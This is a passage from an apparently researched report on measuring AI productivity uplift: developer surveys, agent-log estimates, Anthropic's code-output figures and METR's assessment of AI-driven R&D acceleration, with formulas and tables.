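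Demirer and colleagues followed developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits declined and then held steady through the summer of 2025. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. There was no such rise among early users of GitHub Copilot's autocomplete in 2022, when the model behind it didn't change. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the growing effect of agents came more from better models than from practice.

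This is evidence against a flat reading of Hua's result, but all the early adopters gained access to Opus 4.5 at the same time, so anything else that changed that winter, including Claude Code itself, could have contributed. Hua's upgrade comparison does subtract the change among people who stayed on another model. The studies also measure different things. Commits are an early stage of the work, where Demirer and colleagues find much larger effects than at later stages, and Hua's window ends a week after each release, before most people have changed how they work.

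### Why a second improvement can be harder to see than the first

Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model can already do. On the invented success curve from earlier, $p = h/(h+t)$, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on 92% of one-hour tasks, and doubling its horizon raises that to 96%. A developer's first agent can therefore do nearly all of those tasks, and upgrading it adds only four percentage points. The newer model would help far more with 12-hour tasks, but only if developers started delegating them.

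Another explanation is that the stages after writing code don't speed up as much. Demirer and colleagues describe how a gain passes from one stage to the next with this formula:

$$G_{\text{next}} = \big(\theta\,G^{\rho} + 1 - \theta\big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

$G$ is the factor by which output rises at one stage, and $G_{\text{next}}$ is the resulting factor at the next. $\theta$ measures how strongly the next stage depends on material from the previous stage, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between that material and human effort. Fitting the autocomplete results gave a $\theta$ of about 0.75 and a $\sigma$ of about 0.25, so $\rho$ is -3.

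| Rise in output at one stage | Rise at the next stage |
|---|---|
| 2x | 1.43x |
| 4x | 1.56x |
| Unlimited | 1.59x |

The first doubling raises output at the next stage by 43%, and the second adds less than 10% to that. As in the time-share formula, the gain is limited because some of the work still proceeds at human speed. The fit is only suggestive, since it uses two numbers to describe five steps. Agents have already exceeded its prediction, increasing pull requests far more than a tool that only wrote code would. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents help directly with later stages. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers expect improving AI to ease the remaining bottlenecks.

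### Where the extra work waits

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 40 pull requests a week. Before AI, developers open 30 and the reviewers get through them all. With AI, developers open 45, so the team merges 40 and the queue grows by five a week. A better model then raises the number opened to 60, but the team still merges 40 and the queue grows by 20 a week. Adopting AI raised output by a third, but the upgrade didn't raise it further and made the wait for review longer.

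The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* faced this problem and partly avoided it by relying less on human review. Requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from about 19% of requests to 84%.

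Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that got comments from a person took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge or closure. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. So the company merged twice as many requests per developer largely by letting more of them through without comments from a person. The stable rate of reversals is reassuring, but with fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to find.

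Review is also declining elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the typical rate for AI-assisted ones was eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people who get little review.

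Software can also go largely unused after its release. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. Together, each month's new apps received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps are worse or people have no more attention to give them, and the data don't show which.

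A review queue can't explain Hua's result, however, because most of those developers merged their own work within half an hour. If something held them back, it happened before the pull request, while they were deciding what to build, describing it to the agent or checking the result, and merge records don't include that time.

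## What do workers' own estimates and work logs show over time?

Researchers can study the work developers do before a pull request by asking them about it or by reading logs of their sessions with agents. Both methods are easy enough to repeat often. But neither measures how long the same work would have taken without AI, so someone has to guess.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and using agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

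METR found the survey participants through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, and its staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR paid about 70% of the participants, $200 on average. People with strong views on AI were probably more likely to finish a long survey about it, so the results may not hold for programmers in general.

The median respondent reported a 3x speed gain. METR also asked about value in three ways: how many months respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. The median gains in value ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

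Answers to the months and fraction questions should roughly match, because someone who needs two months to do one month's work delivers half as much in a month. METR was surprised to find a meaningful discrepancy.

For one of the value questions, METR also asked about the previous and following years:

| | March 2025, recalled | March 2026 | March 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median value uplift | 1.3x | 2x | 2.5x |

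The median therefore grew by a factor of 1.54 in the first year, and respondents expected it to grow by a factor of only 1.25 in the second. The 2x median for March 2026 is at the top of the range for the three value questions. Changing the wording of the question can move the median by a factor of 1.4, almost as much as the growth reported for the first year.

### Why people report more speed than value

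Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI makes them quick, could explain the gap. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours of work, the same output would take 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the speed gain is 156/40, or 3.9x.

The academic would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If it is worth 12 hours of their usual work, the week produces 48 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, a gain of only 1.2x. If it is worth four hours of their usual work, the week produces no gain in value.

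METR had expected such cases to produce a larger gap between speed and value than it found. Some respondents may have answered the value questions, which METR says are harder to think about, as if they were about speed.

### Do the answers hold up?

METR's staff reported lower value gains than any other group. They knew that developers in METR's first trial had greatly overestimated their speed with AI, and may have lowered their own estimates to compensate. METR leans weakly towards this explanation, but its staff may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

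METR examined the seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. Two had public output that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two others because they described agents doing more than METR thought agents could. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It didn't have enough information to judge the other two. These seven extreme answers are a poor guide to how wrong the median is, because an answer of 100x affects the median no more than an answer of 3x.

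Another check is how much salary respondents said they would give up to keep AI for a month. The median answer was 29%. If pay were proportional to the value of someone's work, they would break even at an uplift of 1/0.71, or 1.4x. That is close to the survey's lower estimates, but pay isn't proportional in practice. An employer receives most of the benefit when an employee gets more done, and an employee may want to keep AI simply because it makes work more pleasant.

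The 29% is also a rough figure. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from respondents' employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. Respondents also didn't have to give up anything. METR suggests that a future survey take away some respondents' AI for a month, which would make the answers more serious but bring back the problem of people refusing to take part.

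### A series recalled at one sitting

The figures for 2025, 2026 and 2027 all come from the same people in the same months, so the sample can't change between dates as it can in repeated surveys. Each respondent also probably interprets the question the same way for all three years.

A respondent who recalls 1.3x for March 2025 and reports 2x now is expressing a single opinion about how much AI has improved. A good recent week with an agent may lead them to raise the present figure and lower the past one, since the old tools now seem clumsy. Respondents had started using agents in about August 2025 on average, so many were using AI quite differently in March.

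The recalled 1.3x matches what people said at the time. Developers in METR's first trial expected a 1.32x speedup before their tasks and estimated 1.25x afterwards. This suggests hindsight hasn't distorted the recalled figure much, though the trial had only sixteen developers and asked about speed.

METR's data cleaning slightly biased the results toward rising uplift. METR gave each response points for suspicious answers and removed responses with more than five points. A fall in uplift from one date to another counted as suspicious, so METR would have removed a respondent just for saying that uplift had halved and would halve again. This is a flaw in a survey meant to detect whether uplift is falling, but METR removed only ten of 359 responses, which can't have moved the median much.

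### What happens when a survey is repeated

The software company Atlassian surveys developers every year, and the gains they report from AI haven't risen steadily. In 2024, Atlassian found that most developers had yet to see any real productivity gains from AI. In 2025, 68% said it saved them more than ten hours a week. In 2026, the share reporting savings of at least ten hours was 26% according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), or 25% according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026).

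Someone who does 50 hours' worth of work in 40 hours has a speedup of 1.25x. The median developer in Atlassian's survey was therefore above roughly 1.25x in 2025 and below it in 2026. METR's respondents estimated their value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later. The two surveys are roughly consistent for 2025, but reported uplift then fell in Atlassian's and rose in METR's.

Atlassian's 2025 survey covered 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, while its 2026 survey covered about 1,100 practitioners and 400 managers around the world. The fall from 68% to about 25% is far too large to be sampling error, but it could partly reflect differences in the companies or countries sampled.

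Respondents may also have come to interpret the question differently. In 2026, 87% of practitioners still said that AI helped them write and ship code faster. If AI lets a developer do 40 hours of work in 30, and the company fills the other ten hours with new projects, the developer may reasonably answer that AI saves no time. Inside IT also reports that 65% had extra work reviewing AI-written code. The fall is therefore weak evidence that uplift fell, but it shows how far yearly survey results can move against the benchmark trend.

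### Estimating time saved from an agent's log

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR tested a method that uses work logs instead of workers' opinions of their own speed. Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. Each transcript records what the user typed, what the agent did and the code it wrote.

The method compares two times for each person on each day:

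1. GPT-4o shortens the transcripts by summarizing the agent's actions, keeping the changes to the code.
2. GPT-5 identifies which requests succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results without AI. Failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents count as zero.
3. The time with AI is the number of ten-minute windows in which the user typed at least one message. A window counts once even if the user was directing several agents.

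Suppose a developer sends messages in 12 different ten-minute windows, which count as two hours in total, and GPT-5 estimates that the successful work would have taken eight hours by hand. The time savings factor is then 4x. Even a message that takes ten seconds to send counts as ten minutes, which lowers the factor. But 30 minutes spent silently reading the agent's code may not count, which raises it.

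| Staff member | Time savings factor | Main agents running at once | Hours a day with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3x | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1x | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9x | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3x | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2x | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1x | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Deng puts the range at about 1.5x to 13x, allowing for day-to-day variation. The median of the seven is 3.9x, not far from the 3x speed gain in METR's survey.

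Deng treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift, and staff member A's results show why. This person worked 11.3 hours on each of 26 days at 11.6x, which comes to roughly 3,400 hours of unaided work in one month, or 85 forty-hour weeks. In their most extreme session, at 196x, they used two messages to have an agent evaluate 23 tools for storing connected data. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken 13 hours by hand, but few people would have evaluated all 23 without AI.

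One staff member checked eight of their own pull requests and found that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If that work were worth nothing, the person's factor would fall by almost half.

GPT-5 also tends to overestimate how long tasks would take without AI. Deng compared its estimates with 34 made by METR staff, and they were typically within a factor of two or three but usually higher. GPT-5 can also count a task as a success when the user gave up without complaining. Several staff members estimated their own daily speedup, and each figure was lower than the estimate from the logs.

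Finally, the logs leave out work done without the agent. In Deng's example, a researcher spends four hours with Claude Code at a 4x speedup and four hours in meetings, so the whole day's speedup is only 2.5x. The speedup from the logs is therefore an upper bound on the overall speedup, but a soft one, because people also use AI outside Claude Code and it could help them even more there. Deng doubts that it does for METR's staff.

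### Logs from several quarters

Logs, unlike trials, let researchers measure earlier periods using the same judge for every date. Epoch AI adapted Deng's method to study 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository over five quarters. Three language models estimated the hours of work in each merged pull request, and Epoch added up the estimates for each contributor on each day they worked.

| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours' worth of work | Days with at least 24 hours' worth |
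|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first quarter's 2.0% is only two of 101 working days. From Q3 2025 to Q2 2026, the share of 24-hour days rose almost twelvefold. The share of extreme days can rise much faster than typical output, so this increase doesn't show that typical output kept pace with the time horizon. If each quarter's daily totals followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the shares in the table would imply that the median day rose from about 4.3 hours' worth of work to 6.3, or 1.5x. At METR's January rate, the horizon doubles about twice in that time, so typical output would have grown roughly 1.2x per doubling.

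The three models often gave different estimates of the hours, and on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. But they ranked the pull requests by size very similarly, which matters more for a trend, because estimates that are always double the true hours still grow at the right rate.

Cadillac tasks are harder to correct for because they probably become more common as agents improve. If so, the upper bound gets looser every year, and logs overstate both the level of value uplift and its growth.

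### When does bias cancel out of a trend?

Survey answers have a similar problem. Let $U$ be true uplift, $R$ the reported figure and $b$ the factor by which people overestimate, so $R = bU$. Growth between two surveys is then

$$\frac{R_2}{R_1} = \frac{b_2}{b_1} \times \frac{U_2}{U_1}$$

If $b$ stays the same, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reported growth equals true growth. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The table applies that to METR's recalled 1.3x for March 2025, with three possible biases for the 2x a year later:

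| Overestimate in March 2026 | True uplift, 2025 | True uplift, 2026 | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 0.87x | 1.67x | 1.92x |
| 1.5x, as before | 0.87x | 1.33x | 1.54x |
| 2x | 0.87x | 1.00x | 1.15x |

The reported figures are the same in every row, but true uplift might have almost doubled or barely changed.

The bias in developers' estimates is likely to change over time. Developers who have rarely worked without AI in the past year have to guess how fast they would be without it, and may guess too low, which would inflate the uplift they report. Enthusiasm for a new agent could have the same effect. But people may become better judges as they gain experience, and well-known results such as METR's 19% slowdown may make them more cautious. That would lower reported uplift even if the tools were improving.

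Studies differ on whether developers overestimate or underestimate their gains from AI. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) describes research at a Norwegian public-sector IT organization, where developers felt more productive with AI but activity in 703 repositories didn't rise significantly. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites an experiment in which people underestimated their gains from GitHub Copilot.

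Workers' opinions can also match their logs. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of respondents said AI tools had made them more productive. In the logs, the number of characters typed rose by 587 each month for AI users and by 75 for non-users. But characters typed are a poor measure of useful work, and 587 characters is only about 15 lines of code.

METR wants to survey the same participants again. This would collect answers at the time instead of relying on recollection, and show whether those who forecast 2.5x for March 2027 report 2.5x when that date comes. It wouldn't show whether the bias in their estimates had changed unless researchers also timed some of the respondents with and without AI at each date. The only study METR knows of that has both surveyed and timed the same people is its own first trial.

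### Reported gains beside the time horizon

Reported value uplift grew 1.54-fold in a year, while the best time horizon grew much faster over the same period. Dubach gives METR's estimates as 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. That twelvefold increase is about 3.6 doublings, so reported uplift grew 1.13-fold per doubling. If we use METR's January doubling time instead, the horizon grew 6.9-fold in a year and reported uplift grew 1.17-fold per doubling.

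Both are close to 1.14x, the lower of the two estimates from METR's trials (the higher is 1.26x), but the comparison is weak because it sets opinions about the value of a person's work against an agent's success on assigned tasks. The horizons are for the best models at each date, while respondents used a mixture of tools and had barely had time to learn Opus 4.6. That model's horizon is also very uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on such tasks as illegitimate. At the ends of the 5.3-to-66-hour interval, reported uplift grows by 1.20x or 1.07x per doubling.

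Still, uplift could have grown as fast as the horizon only if the bias in respondents' estimates had changed enormously. If true uplift started at 0.87x and grew twelvefold, respondents were producing about ten times as much with AI in March 2026 as without it, while telling METR they were producing twice as much. Even with the slower 6.9-fold growth, they would have been producing six times as much.

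## What do AI companies' internal records show?

A company whose records go back to before AI was much use to programmers can compare its staff's output then and now, so nobody has to work without AI for the comparison. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

### Eight times as much code

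The comparison has no control group, and Anthropic's staff and projects also changed in those years. But an existing trend can't explain the rise in output per person, because output was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

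Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

Anthropic also describes the figure as the output of the "typical engineer", but Kwa notes that it is total code divided by the number of contributors. A few prolific people could raise that average well above most of their colleagues' output. If nine of ten contributors each wrote four times as much code as before and the other wrote 44 times as much, the average would be eight times as much.

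### From code output to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa used the eightfold figure to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers. His simplest formula is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

$M$ is the factor by which code output has risen, and $\beta$ is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. $U$ is researcher uplift, a form of value uplift. An uplift of 2x means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. If half of working time was spent on coding before AI, $U$ is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. This is the square-root formula that METR used for its engineer, with code in place of pull requests and everything else in place of documents. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding.

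The assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding is a guess, roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The formula's result depends heavily on that share, rising from 1.9x at 30% to 4.3x at 70%.

The square root also implies a particular elasticity of substitution between code and other work, namely 1. For other elasticities, written $\sigma$ here, Kwa combines two equations:

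$$U = \big(\beta\,g^{\,\sigma-1} + 1 - \beta\big)^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

The first is Cunningham's formula for value uplift, with $g$ as the speedup on each hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows $g$, but the second equation gives the value it must have had for code output to rise eightfold:

| Elasticity ($\sigma$) | Speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
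|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who get faster at coding spend more of their time on other tasks, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster. If code is a good substitute, they spend more hours coding, so a modest speedup is enough to produce that much code. Researcher uplift is close to 2.8x in both cases.

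A trial that timed coding tasks would measure $g$ instead, so the elasticity would matter a great deal. Code output is more informative because it already reflects how people used the time they saved.

The close agreement is partly luck. The effects of changing the elasticity cancel almost exactly when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of $e$), and 8 happens to be close. If output had risen 20-fold, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would give estimates of 3.4x and 6.0x. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

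AI probably helps less with high-stakes code, where mistakes do serious damage, than with low-stakes code such as quick scripts. Kwa therefore assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers split their coding time equally between the two before AI, they would have to write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast to produce eight times as many lines. Researcher uplift would then be 2.49x. Uplift ranges from 2.33x to 2.66x across the time splits that Kwa finds plausible, and his central guess is about 2.5x.

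### What could bring the estimate below 2x

AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa could compare work finished with and without AI for ten developers in METR's first trial. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 to adjust for this leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which reduces the estimate of researcher uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

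Those developers were using early-2025 models, so the correction may not apply to Anthropic. Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by more than about a factor of two. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and later to eight times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that rise, and Kwa has heard that the newest models aren't much wordier than the previous ones. But he concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code might let it bloat.

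Some of the extra code may also do little for research. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI for Cadillac tasks, such as building a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. These tasks probably have some value, because people still choose to spend time on them. Someone who uses AI to write such code 25 times as fast as by hand, instead of writing important code by hand, presumably thinks each line is worth at least 1/25 as much as a line of the important code.

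That reasoning fails if people write code because they enjoy it. Kwa's formulas assume that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, but programming with an agent can be fun, and people may also do it because of company policy or convenience. The more AI speeds up coding, the more each misspent hour adds to the total amount of code.

Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, an author of both METR trial reports, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of a single measure. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half the code might have very little value. Real code output would then have risen only about 2.7-fold, and the square root of that is 1.6x. Rush also worries more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic's definition covers anyone who has written code in the past twelve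 months, so a change in who contributes could move the average even if nobody's output changed.

Uplift could instead be higher than Kwa's formulas suggest, because they include only AI's speedup of coding. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as fast at everything else, the 2.83x would become 3.22x.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent answering it, and to say whether it considers the survey meaningful. The question's wording can affect the answers a lot, as it did in METR's survey.

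METR (2026) had already criticized the survey of model use in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, staff were informally reporting about 12x uplift from unreleased models. Taken at face value, the figures imply that uplift tripled in seven or eight months. At METR's January rate, the time horizon would also have roughly tripled in that period, so these reports, unlike METR's survey, suggest that uplift kept pace. But the earlier figure comes from a poll and the 12x figure from informal reports, possibly by different people answering a different question. Staff who use the newest models most may also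 be the most likely to volunteer a number.

### Why doubling researchers' speed doesn't double progress

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. That looks inconsistent with a researcher uplift of 2.5x. Kwa thinks the two figures probably measure different things, though Anthropic hasn't published its method.

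AI research also needs computing power to train models and test ideas. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait just as long for it to run. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

$$\text{speedup of research} = (\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in computing power})^{0.45}$$

With computing power unchanged, a researcher uplift of 2.83x speeds up research by 1.77x, and Kwa's central guess of 2.5x speeds it up by 1.66x. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5x. The April statement also predates most of the code counted in the eightfold figure. Output in early 2026 was 5.8-fold, and the square root of that gives a researcher uplift of 2.4x, which speeds up research by 1.62x. Whether that is "well short of" a doubling is debatable, but the statement doesn't contradict Kwa's estimate.

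Growth in computing power can also speed up progress without any contribution from AI. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which by the same formula makes research 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold excludes this effect, so estimating uplift from the pace of progress requires removing it first.

Anthropic's later statements moved closer to saying that AI had doubled its research speed. Its August 2026 risk report described research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident that the speedup was below 2 because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version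 that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then published its own estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

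METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained 1.9 times as many points per year since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on METR's analysis choices, and alternatives give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the result to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

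*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz accepts that, with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate, which would be weaker evidence that AI was steadily speeding up research.

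Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In reporting this estimate, AP (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR limits the claim to well-specified tasks and says it is uncertain how the claim relates to wider real-world ability.

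METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors contributed to the speedup in late 2025. People were still doing the most important work, and AI wasn't yet making highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

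### How much researcher uplift would that take?

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic makes 90% more progress per year. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it adds 72%, which alone would bring the pace to 1.72 times the old one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also derive an AI-driven speedup of 1.7x from METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and stress that this matters much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

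How much bigger the researcher uplift is depends on the model of research. Greenblatt's formula turns 1.72x into a researcher uplift of 2.7x, close to what Kwa inferred from code. Cotra gets much larger numbers by separating better algorithms from the computing power used to train each model. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and Cotra puts the necessary speedup at two to three times. Better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments. If that matters about as much as researchers' labor, labor has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times.

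Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, has a higher best guess for present uplift, perhaps 10x, but describes it as very uncertain. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help from AI to maintain the new pace.

The table applies both models to METR's range of estimates, with 80% of each acceleration attributed to AI. The figures for Cotra's model assume that half of normal progress came from algorithms. The table leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

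| Pace of progress | Part due to AI | Researcher uplift, Greenblatt's formula | Researcher uplift, Cotra's simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.08x | 1.15x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.7x | 2.7x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 2.7x | 6x |
| 2.9x | 2.52x | 5.4x | 16x |

METR's range is therefore compatible with a researcher uplift anywhere from 1.15x to 16x. For the central estimate, the choice of model alone changes the implied uplift by more than a factor of two.

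### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment. METR says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the present acceleration are also missing. Outsiders can therefore debate the index, but they can't check the 80% figure.

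Mowshowitz thinks the report implies that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations are very uncertain how to combine it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

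METR disclosed several possible influences on its work. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a July filing for its share listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to be twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

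### Why this can't test whether uplift keeps pace

METR's trials take a model with a known benchmark score and measure how much faster developers work with it. In the Anthropic assessment, METR instead observes that benchmark scores are rising faster and infers that researchers are getting more done.

That is a reasonable way to estimate uplift, but because the estimate is calculated from benchmark scores, it can't show whether uplift keeps pace with benchmark progress. If Anthropic began training its models more heavily on the kinds of task in its index, scores would rise faster, and so would the inferred uplift, even if researchers worked no faster than before.

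Anthropic's code output allows an independent test because it measures uplift without using benchmark scores. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, it rose from 2.5 to eight times the old level. If researchers spend half their working time on coding, their uplift would have risen from 1.58x to 2.83x, a 1.8-fold increase in about six months. Over the same period, the time horizon would have grown 2.6-fold at METR's January rate. Uplift therefore grew about 1.5-fold per doubling of the horizon, faster than the 1.14x and 1.26x implied by METR's trials but still slower than the horizon.

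This is probably an upper estimate. If Anthropic's code also became twice as wordy over those six months, the growth per doubling falls to about 1.2x. Anthropic's staff may have gained access to internal models faster than the public trend suggests, so the horizon of the models they used could have grown more than 2.6-fold.

### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress in October 2026, shortly before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

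The difference between Google and Anthropic may be real, if Google's staff use agents less or have more work that agents can't yet speed up. It could also come from how progress was measured, since METR's estimate for Anthropic fell as low as 1.1 under some methods.

AI could also be giving Google's researchers uplift even if progress is steady. Cotra reasons that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. If hiring and computing power no longer made up for this, progress would slow without AI. AI might then be keeping progress at its previous pace, so Google would see no acceleration even if its researchers were getting far more done with AI than without it.

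Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The lab had also been releasing models faster.

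The two statements can both be true if AI has become a large part of how Google makes progress but has not yet sped it up. Google's situation could also have changed in the weeks between them. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the pace of progress, and a company can release models more often by making each one a smaller improvement. The October report is better evidence on whether progress has sped up, because it addresses that question directly.
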